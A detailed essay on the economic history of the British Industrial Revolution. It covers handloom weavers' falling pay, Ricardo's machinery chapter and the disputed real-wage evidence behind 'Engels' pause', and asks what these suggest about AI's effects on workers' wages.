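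| Year | Handloom cotton weavers | One weaver's weekly earnings (shillings) | A family's weekly earnings near Colne (shillings) | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | – | hardly any |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 20 | – | few |
| 1813–14 | 212,000 | – | 52 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 8.25 | 23.3 | 14,150 |
| 1829–30 | 240,000 | 6.25 | 13.5 | 55,500 |
| 1833 | 213,000 | – | 12 | about 100,000 |

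Handloom weavers' earnings fell by 59 percent between 1806 and 1820, and by more than half in real terms. Yet in 1820 power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 weavers, while 240,000 worked at handlooms. Piece rates for muslin at Bolton had been falling since about 1800, when there were few power looms and they were hardly faster than a handloom weaver.

Each power loom came to do more than a handloom, so counting looms understates the effect of power looms. Guest estimated that it would take 875 handlooms to weave as much as a factory with 200 power looms and 125 workers. At that rate, the 2,400 power looms of 1813 could have replaced about 10,500 handlooms, roughly 5 percent of the total, and the 14,150 of 1820 could have replaced about 62,000. Power looms were therefore too rare to explain the early fall in pay, but by 1820 they were serious competition. The power loom counts are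 rough and may be too high, since Guest, writing in 1823, put the number in Britain at "not less than ten thousand".

Pay also moved in ways that the spread of power looms cannot explain. A family's earnings near Colne fell from 52 shillings a week in 1814 to about 27 in 1816. A weaver's weekly pay near Oldham fell by more than half between 1814 and 1817, then rose from 6.5 shillings to 10 by 1819. Manufacturers were adding power looms throughout those years, so if the looms had been the main influence, pay should not have risen by about half after 1817.

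### Crowding, peace and immigration

An oversupply of weavers better explains the early fall in pay. The work was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so the high pay of the 1790s drew people in, and the number of weavers kept growing long after pay had fallen. Weavers worked longer hours to make up for the lower rates, which put still more cloth on the market. By the 1830s some reportedly worked fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week. *The Industrial Revolution* describes a strike by 10,000 weavers in 1813 and rejects machinery as the cause of their distress, because the power loom had barely come into use.

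The war with Napoleon ended in 1815. Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, explained how peace could lower wages. When the taxes that had paid for soldiers and sailors ended, taxpayers spent the money on wine and furniture instead, and the discharged men had to compete with everyone else for work. A trade that anyone could learn quickly was an obvious one for them to try, though nobody counted how many did.

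Irish immigrants added to the competition in the west of Scotland, where weavers' wages were exceedingly low, according to *The Industrial Revolution*. Immigrants and cotton weavers trying to escape the power loom also went into linen weaving, which crowded the trade and lowered its pay before anyone had applied the power loom to linen. The linen case is useful for thinking about AI because the power loom hurt linen weavers before it could do their work.

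After 1820 the power loom was much more to blame. The number of power looms rose about sevenfold by 1833, and earnings near Colne fell by another half. Even then, the power loom did its worst damage in slumps. A report of 1827, reprinted in *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers* (2017), says that growing trade had at first absorbed nearly all the displaced weavers. When trade faltered, they faced both less demand for cloth and more machines weaving it. A family near Colne that earned 19 shillings a week in 1825 earned less than 12 in 1826. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* dates the final ruin of the weavers' way of life in east Lancashire to the depression of those years, after decades of decline.

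People who had no sympathy for the weavers gave much the same account as the weavers themselves, who had a reason to exaggerate because they were petitioning Parliament for help. Much of the evidence comes from inquiries into those petitions. In 1835, a parliamentary committee calculated how much food a weaver's weekly earnings would buy. Around 1800, they bought 100 pounds of flour, 55 pounds of meat, or 826 pounds of potatoes. The committee's average across four foods fell from 281 pounds for 1797–1804 to 103 pounds for 1818–1825.

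### Why the weavers stayed

By 1820 cotton factory workers earned about a quarter more than handloom weavers, and the gap was growing. The historian David Landes thought the weavers stayed at their looms out of obstinacy, because they would not give up their independence for factory discipline. In E. P. Thompson's more sympathetic account, weavers who entered a mill became "hands" and gave up working at home, where the whole family worked together, stopped for meals when it chose and could talk or sing at the loom.

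Acemoglu and Johnson accept that independence mattered, but they think the lack of other jobs mattered more. Cotton factories grew too slowly before the 1820s to take in many weavers, and Lancashire had no other booming industry. Factory owners also had little interest in hiring grown men. In Guest's example, 100 of the 125 workers were under twenty, so even a forty-year-old weaver who was willing to work in a factory might well have been passed over for someone younger, such as his daughter.

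The handloom trade therefore shrank slowly, and much of the decline came after 1831. It still had 188,000 weavers in 1835, but only 53,000 in 1847 and 3,000 in 1862. Meanwhile, factories hired so many people that the whole cotton industry employed about 371,000 in 1850, almost the same as in 1820. As in bootmaking, the similar totals don't show the change in who had the jobs. Acemoglu and Johnson also find that real wages in cotton factories hardly rose between about 1820 and 1850.

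### Ricardo's chapter on machinery

David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. He reasoned that if a machine put some stocking makers out of work, the owner of the money that used to pay them would still want to profit from it, and so would hire people to make something else.

By 1821 Ricardo had seen a gap in this argument, because the money may be tied up in the machine. The new chapter of his *Principles* gives an example. A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 of it in buildings and tools and £13,000 to pay wages. In a normal year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, which covers their wages and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 worth of goods. After taking out the usual £2,000 profit, the capitalist has £5,500 left for the next year's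 wages.

The capitalist is no poorer, since the buildings, tools, machine and wage money still add up to £20,000, and the machine was worth building as long as it brings in the same £2,000 a year. But the money for wages has fallen by 58 percent. Ricardo argued more generally that owners care about profit, while employment depends on total output, and a machine can maintain or even raise profit while output falls. He concluded that workers' opinion that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

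Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He wrote that, in practice, inventions come gradually and are mostly funded by new savings rather than money that already pays wages. He also argued that if Britain refused to use machines, its capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home. In his *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), the economist Nassau Senior treated Ricardo's case as one of only two exceptions to the rule that machinery does not lower the general level of wages. The other was a machine that uses up more of the goods workers live on than it produces.

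The MIT initiative and Knowable Magazine say the weavers changed Ricardo's mind. Acemoglu and Johnson more cautiously call it likely. Ricardo had rejected a similar argument from the writer John Barton in 1817, so something other than theory may have persuaded him later. In 1819 Ricardo joined a parliamentary committee on poor relief, just as the weavers' protests were reaching a peak. But nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind, and his chapter mentions neither handloom weavers nor power looms. His example doesn't fit the weavers very well either. The workers in it lose their jobs because their employer has spent the wage money on a machine, whereas the weavers' pay fell while their numbers were rising.

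A letter he wrote in June 1821 is closer to present worries about AI. He wrote that if machinery could do all the work people do, "there would be no demand for labor".

### What Acemoglu and Johnson conclude about AI

Acemoglu and Johnson use the weavers to argue that higher productivity doesn't automatically raise wages. Wages depend on the marginal product of labor, the extra output from one more worker when other inputs stay the same, rather than on output per worker. An almost fully automated warehouse has very high output per worker, but one more worker would add little, so its owner has no reason to bid up pay. In their view, automation raises wages only if it also creates new tasks for people or enough extra demand for workers in related jobs. Mechanized weaving did neither on a large scale, partly because machines already did most of the spinning.

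They add that workers need enough power to claim a share of the gains. Cotton workers could not vote or legally bargain together, and mill owners informally agreed not to hire people who had quit a neighboring mill. They argue that workers face the same risk today if employers use AI to replace some of them and watch the rest more closely. They would prefer AI that gives people better information for solving problems, and they think companies and governments can choose to develop it.

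The general warning is sound, but the weavers of 1806 to 1820 are weaker evidence for it than Acemoglu and Johnson suggest, because crowding in the trade and the end of the war explain much of the fall in weavers' pay. The decades after 1820 are better evidence, and so are the hand spinners, whom Acemoglu and Johnson treat as the happier case. Spinning machines created well-paid work in a related job, weaving, as their theory requires, but most of it went to people other than the spinners, and it lasted only until inventors mechanized weaving too. If AI makes software cheaper to write, for example, firms may need more testers, who will do well for as long as AI cannot do the testing.

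## Did British workers gain from the Industrial Revolution?

Most British workers were neither hand spinners nor handloom weavers, so the losses in those trades do not show how workers in general fared. People who argue about AI disagree about this. Fortune's *Why your boss loves AI and you hate it* (2026) says that productivity soared in the early 1800s while pay "remained stagnant for more than 50 years". The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* reports that Silicon Valley's "thought leaders" often mention this stagnation. Others reply that the Industrial Revolution soon made workers better off, and ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) calls the story of stagnation contested at best.

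Both claims are too strong. Estimates of how much the average real wage rose between 1780 and 1840 run from 12 percent to 46.5 percent, or from about 0.2 to 0.6 percent a year. Pay rose, but even the highest estimate implies slow growth by modern standards. According to Econlib, economists agree that industrialization eventually made ordinary people richer but disagree about when. Pessimists see no marked improvement before the 1840s or 1850s, while most optimists think living standards were rising by the 1810s or 1820s, if not earlier.

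### How historians build a real wage series

Nobody at the time measured the average wage in Britain, so historians estimate it from scattered records of what employers paid. The economic historian Gregory Clark built one such series, described in *Average Earnings and Retail Prices, UK, 1209-2010* (2011), from the day wages of farm workers, coal miners and building workers, weighted by the share of men in each kind of work. He used building workers' wages to represent those of all workers in manufacturing and services, so the series does not directly include the collapse in handloom weavers' pay.

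Clark's average includes women and children only by assuming that they always made up the same share of the workforce as in 1866 and always earned the same proportion of men's wages. The end of hand spinning therefore cannot affect the average.

Clark also has to convert day wages into yearly earnings. Farm workers earned 61 percent more than usual in the six weeks of harvest and 32 percent more in two weeks of haymaking, so he adds 8.6 percent to their ordinary day wage. He then assumes that people worked 300 days a year, though many other historians assume 250. Both assumptions give the same growth in earnings, but both understate the growth if people began to work more days per year.

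Prices are just as hard to measure. In London in 1827, an insane asylum paid 13 pence a gallon for milk, a guild paid 20 and the King's household paid 24. A historian who had the asylum's accounts for one decade and the King's for the next would find inflation that never happened. Clark therefore adjusts for the buyer, the place and the quality of the goods. He estimates bread prices from the cost of wheat, labor, fuel and other inputs instead of using recorded prices, because the government regulated bread before 1815 and bakers may have changed its quality.

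The last step is to decide how much each price counts, because the same wages and prices can produce different estimates of the real wage. Suppose a laborer's pay rises from 10 shillings a week to 13, an increase of 30 percent, while food prices rise by 20 percent, rents rise by 60 percent and clothes become 40 percent cheaper. If the basket is 70 percent food, 10 percent rent and 20 percent clothes, its cost rises by 12 percent and the real wage by 16 percent. If it is 60 percent food, 20 percent rent and 20 percent clothes, its cost rises by 16 percent and the real wage by only 12 percent. If it is 50 percent food, 10 percent rent and 40 percent clothes, its cost does not change and the real wage rises by the full 30 percent.

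These made-up numbers resemble the real problem, because factories made cotton cloth much cheaper but did little to lower the price of bread or a room in Manchester. The right weights depend on whose living standards a historian wants to measure. Clark's basket is meant to represent all wage earners, including fairly prosperous ones, so it includes some spending on servants. A basket for the poorest families would give more weight to food.

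By one of Clark's estimates, wages were as much as 25 percent higher in towns than in the countryside, but higher living costs, especially rent, offset most of the difference. A laborer who moved to a town could therefore raise the average money wage without living much better. Figures for London alone are less favorable than Clark's national ones. DeLong (2023), in *The Hinge of Human History*, concludes from them that industrial prosperity only kept London workers' living standards at about their 1730 level.

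### Five series and why they differ

The table compares the best-known series. The figures for 1780 to 1840 come from *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020). Lindert and Williamson's best-known result covers different years.

| Series | Whose pay | Rise in real pay, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|---|
| Lindert and Williamson (1983) | Men working full time in selected occupations | Nearly 100% for 1820–1850 |
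| Feinstein (1998) | Manual workers in Great Britain | 12% |
| Allen (2007, 2009) | The same workers, with a revised price index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) | Unskilled men in England hired by the year | 35% |
| Clark (2010) | Farm, mining and building workers in England | 46.5% |

Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson started the modern debate. According to UMass Dartmouth's *The Standard of Living Debate and the British Industrial Revolution* (2016), they concluded that real wages stagnated for a long time and then nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, a larger gain than earlier optimists had found. Their figures are for full-time earnings and so leave out time without work, but Lindert and Williamson did not think unemployment in the 1840s canceled much of the gain. Robert Allen's later series shows real wages rising only about 33 percent over the same thirty years.

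In *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), Charles Feinstein made new estimates of both earnings and prices, and found much slower growth in real wages. After also adjusting for unemployment, the number of dependents and the costs of living in towns, he concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

Clark (2005) then challenged Feinstein in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, which used building workers' wages and found no trend in real wages before 1800. He later added farm workers and miners to produce the national series in the table. After 1820, his money-wage series and Feinstein's move almost together. They differ most between 1795 and 1815, because Feinstein relied on farm wages that the statistician Arthur Bowley had compiled in 1898. Feinstein worried about Bowley's figures, since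 Bowley had no reliable benchmark between 1795 and 1824 and filled the gap from very little information.

Most of the difference between Clark's 46.5 percent and Feinstein's 12 percent comes from their price indexes. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen (2007) reviewed both indexes, accepted some of Clark's changes and rejected others, and combined the best parts of each into a new index that was much closer to Feinstein's. Allen's real wage series divides Feinstein's money earnings by this new index.

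Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf thought the problem with earlier estimates was the number of days worked. For *Unreal wages* (2018), they collected 6,800 records of what English employers paid men hired for a whole year, so they didn't need to guess how many days a laborer worked. Many of these men also received food and lodging, which Humphries and Weisdorf valued at the price of a modest basket of goods with 2,500 calories a day. They assumed that day laborers worked just enough days to earn as much as men hired by the year, since otherwise people would have switched to the better-paid kind of work.

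Under that assumption, laborers worked well over 300 days a year during the Industrial Revolution, and their yearly incomes, which had been growing since the late sixteenth century, kept growing as factories spread. But only 14 percent of the payments come from the north of England, where most of the cotton mills were, so the evidence is thin for the region that matters most for industrialization. Hiring by the year was also declining. An earlier, 2016 version of the paper reports that farm servants made up between 15 and 38 percent of the agricultural workforce in southeastern England by 1831.

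Crafts writes in a footnote that there is no good reason to prefer the wage data of Clark or of Humphries and Weisdorf, but does not explain why. Allen's series deserves some preference over Clark's, because Allen compared the two price indexes item by item. That comparison doesn't address Humphries and Weisdorf's objection, which applies to any series that uses day wages and a fixed working year.

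### The figures behind Engels' pause

*Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, as estimated by Feinstein, rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen called the first period Engels' pause after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book on the English working class accused industrialists of growing rich on workers' misery. Carl Benedikt Frey repeated the 46 and 12 percent figures in *The Technology Trap* (2019) as a warning about AI, and an article in the IMF's magazine (2025) also describes Allen's pattern.

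Crafts found that Allen's figure of 46 percent for growth in output per worker was too high. Using the same sources, he got 39 percent, and newer estimates of British output give 38 percent. Allen had output figures for only a few benchmark years, with none between 1831 and 1860, so he had to interpolate the figure for 1840, on which the comparison depends. The 12 percent growth in real wages was Feinstein's figure, while Allen's own series gives 18 percent. With these changes, output per worker grew about twice as fast as real wages instead of nearly four times as fast.

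The next table shows Crafts's figures by decade, rounded to whole numbers, with 1770 set at 100. The real wages are Allen's. The last column divides the same money wages by the average price of everything Britain produced, instead of by the cost of what workers bought.

| Year | Output per worker | Real wage | Wage relative to prices of British output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
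| 1780 | 104 | 105 | 97 |
| 1790 | 104 | 109 | 98 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
| 1810 | 119 | 110 | 110 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 |

In these figures, the real wage rose by less than 5 percent between 1790 and 1830, while output per worker rose by about 20 percent. A boy who started work at fifteen in 1790 would have been fifty-five before average pay rose much. Real wages then rose by 30 percent between 1830 and 1850, faster than output per worker. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative dates the flat period from the late 1700s into the 1820s, which fits Allen's series better than Fortune's "more than 50 years" does.

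But output per worker was growing slowly too. In the fifty years after 1770 it rose by only 16 percent, while the real wage rose by 12 percent. If wages had kept up with output, a worker in 1820 would have been only about 4 percent better off than he actually was. These figures contradict Fortune's claim that productivity soared. Crafts concludes that the puzzle of the early Industrial Revolution is why so many famous inventions did so little for productivity.

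### Did workers get a smaller share?

Accounts of Engels' pause usually add that owners took income that would otherwise have gone to workers. Allen estimated that labor's share of national income fell from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 49 percent in 1840, while Crafts thinks it rose slightly. They disagree mainly because the same wage can be worth different amounts to the worker who earns it and the employer who pays it.

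Suppose a cotton worker spends all her pay on bread. If her pay and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth halves, her real wage does not change, but her employer has to sell twice as much cloth to pay her. Something similar happened across the British economy. Export prices fell so far that a given quantity of British exports bought about 44 percent fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801, so wages rose faster relative to the prices of British goods than relative to workers' living costs.

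The labor share depends on what employers pay out of what they sell, so it has to use the prices of output. The formula is

labor share = (money wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker.

Between 1800 and 1840, the wage measured this way rose by 34 percent and output per worker by 26 percent. Crafts multiplies Allen's labor share for 1800, 55.8 percent, by 1.34 ÷ 1.26, which gives about 59 percent for 1840. Allen had divided the wage by workers' living costs, because nobody had yet published a yearly price index for British output.

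Allen had foreseen part of this objection. He checked his result using money values alone, with no price index, and still found that the labor share fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. But that check relied on older estimates of national income, and most later estimates disagree with its result. Clark estimates that the labor share rose from 57.7 percent in 1800 to 64.5 percent in 1840. Allen later estimated the share from tables from the period that list the number and income of families in each class, and got 56.6 percent for both 1798 and 1846.

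Profits grew from 17 percent of national income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860 by Crafts's estimate, but landowners' share fell from 22 percent to 8.5 percent, so most of the increase in factory owners' share came out of landowners' share.

So the evidence for a long fall in the labor share is weak, while the evidence that workers' living standards rose slowly is much stronger. People who cite Engels' pause in discussions of AI often treat the two claims as one. Crafts writes that the Industrial Revolution is "not a template" for a technology that raises productivity quickly at labor's expense. *Techno-economics (1)* quotes him and infers that people who warn of mass unemployment from AI are predicting something that has never happened. But Crafts was writing about national averages, and he says in the same paper that mechanization had a "devastating" effect on some workers, most notoriously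 the handloom weavers.

In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), Allen again described the average real wage as flat from 1770 to 1840, and added that wages became more unequal. His explanation for the lag in wages involves investment and population growth, but whether it is right is a separate question from whether the lag happened.

### What wages leave out

If a laborer's daily pay stays the same but he works 325 days a year instead of 250, his yearly income rises by 30 percent, but he loses 75 days of rest. Humphries and Weisdorf's finding that incomes grew and Feinstein's finding that wages stayed nearly flat could both be right if British laborers increased their working days in this way.

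Hans-Joachim Voth worked out when people were at work from the statements of court witnesses, who often mentioned what they had been doing when a crime took place. He found evidence that people worked much longer years in 1800 than in 1760, largely because fewer of them took Mondays and religious holidays off. His estimates imply a working year of as many as 330 days. Clark doubts that the change was so large. He compared yearly with daily pay, as Humphries and Weisdorf did, and found a working year of about 257 days in the late sixteenth century and 280 to 311 in the 1870s, an increase of 10 to 15 percent over three centuries. If Clark is right, longer hours explain little of the growth in yearly incomes.

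Most series also track men's earnings, although families lived on what all their members earned. Sara Horrell and Jane Humphries collected working families' budgets and found that family incomes grew more slowly than men's earnings, with large differences between occupations. The loss of hand-spinning work is part of the reason. If a farm laborer's wage rose by a shilling but his wife lost a shilling's income from spinning, the family was no better off.

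Looking only at manual wages can also understate the gains, because some people left manual work. The number of lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, rose from 253,000 (8.6 percent of all families) in 1798 to 649,000 (15.4 percent) in 1846. Workers' families stayed at about 61 percent of the total, so this was a real increase in better positions, though the figures do not show whose children got them.

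Health got worse for many people just as wages began to rise. Roderick Floud and two colleagues studied the heights of military recruits, which depend partly on food and disease in childhood. They found that men born between 1825 and 1850 were shorter than those born just before. Critics point out that most recruits were volunteers. When civilian jobs pay well, fewer tall, healthy men enlist, so the average recruit can get shorter even if the population does not.

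Deaths in the towns are harder to dismiss. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy at birth in the large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s, when the national figure was around 40. Many of the dead were small children in crowded districts with bad water and few sewers. Wage series would count a family's move to Manchester for higher wages as a gain even if one of its children died there.

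### What historians accept and what they dispute

Few economic historians would now defend either popular claim as stated. Most accept that real wages grew slowly at best before about 1820, that clear gains had arrived by mid-century, and that some groups lost badly in the meantime. The main exception on the early years is Humphries and Weisdorf, who find that yearly incomes grew throughout.

Historians disagree most about the 1820s and 1830s, when prices were falling and it matters most which basket of goods is used to measure them. They also disagree about how much the working year lengthened and whether labor's share of income ever fell for long.

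The pause is partly a product of the data. The original comparison overstated output growth, and the fall in the labor share came largely from using the wrong prices. But better data have not removed the pause. Crafts finds that real wages lagged behind output by about 0.16 percentage points a year between 1800 and 1830, compared with 0.63 in Allen's original figures. Allen also points out that Clark's index shows a milder pause in wage growth.

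In the Financial Times column *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution* (2026), Sarah O'Connor thinks people worried about AI should stop looking for answers in these series. She calls the data "patchy and unreliable". She also argues that wages would be set differently today, since Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state. Her main objection is that the statistics don't show how industrialization changed work itself. She quotes E. P. Thompson's observation that some of the bitterest conflicts of the period were about things like health, child labor and independence. She recommends the novels of the time and Benjamin Schneider's research on the hand spinners.

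O'Connor is right that British wage series for the 1820s can't be used to predict wages in the 2030s. The institutions are different, and even the estimates of what happened then differ by a factor of almost four. But the series can still rule out some claims. None of the five supports a rapid rise in living standards before 1820, and none shows average real wages falling for half a century. Her own best example also relies on a historian's estimate of the number of hand spinners.

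## Why British wages lagged behind output, and why they later rose

Economic historians have blamed the lag between British wages and output on a shortage of capital, a growing population, expensive food and workers' lack of power. Whether AI could cause a similar lag depends on which explanation is right. If population growth held wages down in 1820, for example, a country with a shrinking workforce has less reason to expect the same result.

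### Allen's model: wages wait for capital

Robert Allen, who named Engels' pause, attributes it to a shortage of capital, which includes houses and roads as well as machines. Inventions such as mechanical spinning made it profitable to build much more capital. While capital was scarce, its owners earned more. Allen estimates that the return on capital rose from about 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners invested part of the extra profit, and after some decades Britain had enough capital to make full use of the new techniques. From then on, wages rose in line with output per worker.

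Allen adapted the economist Robert Solow's standard growth model. In the model, output depends on land, capital and "effective labor", which is the number of workers multiplied by an index of how much technology has raised what each can do. Each year's capital equals last year's, minus 2.4 percent for wear, plus new investment. The results depend mainly on Allen's assumptions about saving and substitution between capital and labor.

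In Solow's version, investment is a fixed fraction of national income. In Allen's, only property owners save, because household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing. He estimates that

investment = 0.196 × profits + 0.138 × rents.

In Allen's figures for 1780, profits were 23.3 percent of national income and rents 21.4 percent, so the formula gives investment of 7.5 percent of income. By 1840 profits were 38.5 percent and rents 12.5 percent, which gives 9.3 percent. Investment rises because profits take a larger share of income. Allen therefore thinks wages could not have kept up with output, because workers would have spent the gains and nobody would have paid for the new mills and houses.

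The elasticity of substitution measures how readily employers replace labor with capital when relative prices change. Allen puts it at about 0.2 in 1810, so a 10 percent rise in wages relative to the cost of capital would lead employers to use only about 2 percent more capital per worker. The elasticity was low partly because each new job in a town required housing and streets, whatever the wage, and partly because most trades had little choice of equipment. In the 1760s, for example, English weavers earned far more than Indian weavers but worked at much the same kind of loom.

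When substitution is this hard, a small shortage of capital shifts a lot of income from labor to capital. If capital falls by 2 percent relative to effective labor, its price relative to labor's rises by about 10 percent, and its income relative to labor's rises by about 8 percent. After 1800 the technology index grew by 1.3 percent a year, up from 0.4 percent, and effective labor grew faster than capital. Each worker supplied more effective labor, but each unit of it earned less. In Allen's account, these two changes roughly canceled out until about 1830.

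Allen fitted the model to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, but used no information about wages or profits between those dates. The simulated wage still stalls and recovers at about the right times, which is good evidence for the model if the starting figures are correct.

Those figures are the weak point. The low elasticity comes from a fall in labor's share that Allen put into the model, from 68 percent in 1770 to 58 percent in 1860. Crafts estimates that the share fell only from 61 to 60 percent over the same period. In Crafts's figures, the return on capital rose before 1800 but then hardly changed, from 15.3 percent in 1800 to 15.9 percent in 1840, while in Allen's it doubled over those four decades. Putting Crafts's shares into Allen's saving formula gives investment of 7.6 percent of income in 1800 and 7.3 percent in 1840, so a shift toward profits would not explain why investment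 grew.

Allen checked his model against Gregory Clark's more optimistic wage series and found that it worked almost as well. But he still divided wages by workers' living costs, the step Crafts rejects. British investment rose from about 6 percent of output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s and 1840s, but it is much less certain that wages had to stagnate to pay for it.

### More people

Population growth sped up from 0.36 percent a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13 percent between 1770 and 1820. When more people work with the same land and tools, each additional worker adds less to output, so wages tend to fall. A review in the TLS (2024), a British literary weekly, points out that peasants' real wages in Western Europe rose substantially after the Black Death had cut the population and, more than a century later, fell when it grew again.

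Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, uses earlier British history to estimate how much population growth should have lowered wages. Before industrialization, the population could grow by just under 0.5 percent a year without a fall in real wages. It then grew faster, and by 1820 Britain had about 35 percent more people than it would have had at that rate. In earlier times a 1 percent rise in population had lowered real wages by about 0.7 percent, so wages should have fallen by about 25 percent, but they rose by 12 percent. Crafts therefore suggests that slow wage growth may have been a good outcome. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, also think that population growth used up much of the early gain in productivity.

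Allen's model also supports this. When he reran it without population growth, wages kept close to output and the pause disappeared, because Britain no longer had to house and equip so many new workers.

Population growth can't be the whole explanation, though. After 1860 the population grew as fast as it had in the first half of the century, yet real wages rose by 1.6 percent a year. Crafts's figure of 25 percent also assumes that people still depended on the land as much as their ancestors had, but by 1801 only 36 percent of British workers were in farming. Even if the true figure is smaller, the fact that wages barely rose while the population surged is not evidence that machines made workers poorer.

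### War and expensive food

Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815. War and bad harvests raised food prices, and the government taxed everyday goods such as beer, salt and soap. After the war, the Corn Laws restricted grain imports until Parliament repealed them in 1846. Workers spent much of their pay on food, so their money wages could rise without buying them much more.

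The Economist concluded in May 2026 that "the villains of the Industrial Revolution were politicians, not machines." It argued that the average employer paid workers reasonably fairly out of what he earned, and that the problem was the cost of living.

Crafts's figures partly support this. Between 1800 and 1840, wages grew faster than output per worker when adjusted for the prices of British output, but rose only 16 percent when adjusted for workers' living costs. In these figures, the entire lag after 1800 comes from the difference between the two sets of prices.

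But politicians were only partly responsible for that difference. Machines made British cotton cheap, and foreigners bought much of it, while British workers mostly needed bread and housing. Cloth would have become cheaper relative to bread even with free trade in grain.

The timing also fits poorly. The war ended in 1815, but real wages rose by only about 4 percent between 1810 and 1830. If the repeal of the Corn Laws had then allowed wages to rise, they should have grown noticeably faster relative to living costs than relative to the prices of British output. But in the 1840s they grew by about 17 percent relative to living costs and 18 percent relative to output prices.

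Allen leaves wars and tariffs out of his model, and suspects they were incidental because the model tracks wages well without them. That is a weak reason to dismiss them, since a model can fit for the wrong reasons. Expensive food probably made the pause in wage growth worse, but it doesn't explain why wages later rose.

### Unions, votes and factory laws

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give the best-known political explanation in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). As in their paper on the weavers, they argue that workers benefit from new technology only if it creates enough new work and they have the power to claim a share of the gains. They say new tasks became important with the railways of the 1830s but widespread only after about 1850. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) similarly says that the reinstatement effect grew stronger in the second half of the nineteenth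 century, with jobs such as engineer and telephone operator.

Workers also gained political power slowly. Fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote before 1832. In the Peterloo Massacre of 1819, the authorities used force to break up a meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester who wanted political reform. Acemoglu and Johnson, in *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI*, write that it took major political reforms to create real democracy, legalize trade unions and change the direction of technology.

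The book, as quoted in Sarewitz (2023), says that employers could pay low wages because workers "were not organized and lacked political power". This implies that wages should have risen after workers gained power, so the statement is more than the truism Sarewitz calls it. The table lists the main reforms alongside real wage growth. The figures up to 1860 come from Crafts's version of Allen's wage series, and the last figure comes directly from Allen.

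| Years | Real wage growth (% a year) | Main reforms |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1830 | 0.15 | Unions become lawful in 1824–25, with tight limits on strikes |
| 1830–1840 | 1.07 | More middle-class men get the vote (1832); Factory Act limits child labor in textile mills (1833) |
| 1840–1850 | 1.60 | Corn Laws repealed (1846); ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills (1847) |
| 1850–1860 | 0.38 | None on this scale |
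| 1860–1900 | 1.61 | Many working men get the vote (1867, 1884); unions gain secure legal status (1871) and the right to picket peacefully (1875) |

Sustained wage growth began in the 1830s, more than thirty years before many working men could vote or unions had secure legal status. The 1832 reform coincided with the start of that growth, but Acemoglu and Johnson themselves say that political change at first strengthened factory owners, whose interests clashed with workers' more directly than the aristocracy's did. The early Factory Acts applied mainly to textiles, and most people worked in other trades. Those laws did protect children and shorten hours, which matters to Acemoglu and Johnson's broader argument about working conditions.

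The Economist goes further and says that the Chartists, a working-class movement for the vote, gained ground only once wage growth resumed in the 1840s. This is doubtful, because they had gathered more than a million signatures on a petition by 1839. But Parliament rejected that petition and two later ones, and workers got the vote too late for it to have started the rise in wages.

The political explanation better fits the period after 1860, when wages grew faster than output per worker and several reforms favored workers. But even in the early 1890s, only about one worker in ten belonged to a union. Cheap American grain and emigration also raised wages in those decades, so it is hard to say how much the reforms added.

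Acemoglu and Johnson's claim about new tasks fits the dates better, since railways spread just as wages began to rise, but it is harder to test. In Noahpinion's *Book review*, the economist Noah Smith asks how anyone knows that the telegraph created more work for operators than it took from messengers. City Journal, a free-market magazine, similarly argues that cheap cloth also created work for shopkeepers, sailors and people who built and repaired the machines. Neither review counts the jobs, and Acemoglu and Johnson do not show that railways created more work on balance than textile machinery did.

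Smith also observes that wages soared in China while it was making most of the world's clothes with descendants of the British machines. China had neither competitive elections nor independent unions, so this is evidence against the view that wages can't rise unless workers have political power. It is weaker evidence against the argument about technology, because China was adopting mature machines and selling to rich countries, whereas Britain had to invent the machines and find the buyers.

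Economic historians disagree about the book *Power and Progress*. One of them, in a hostile review for the Cato Institute also titled *Power and Progress*, says that Acemoglu and Johnson use history uncritically and that workers owe their gains to competition, because when one firm makes a fortune, others copy it and prices fall. That may well explain why people are so much richer than in 1800, but not why British wages were slow to rise before 1830, when cotton was already highly competitive. Caprettini (2023), in *D. Acemoglu and S. Johnson, Power and Progress*, is far more favorable and thinks it likely that societies can choose among several technological paths. He wanted more examples of paths that societies considered and rejected. Without them, it is hard to judge whether British inventors could have built something better for weavers than the power loom.

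### "Not a template"

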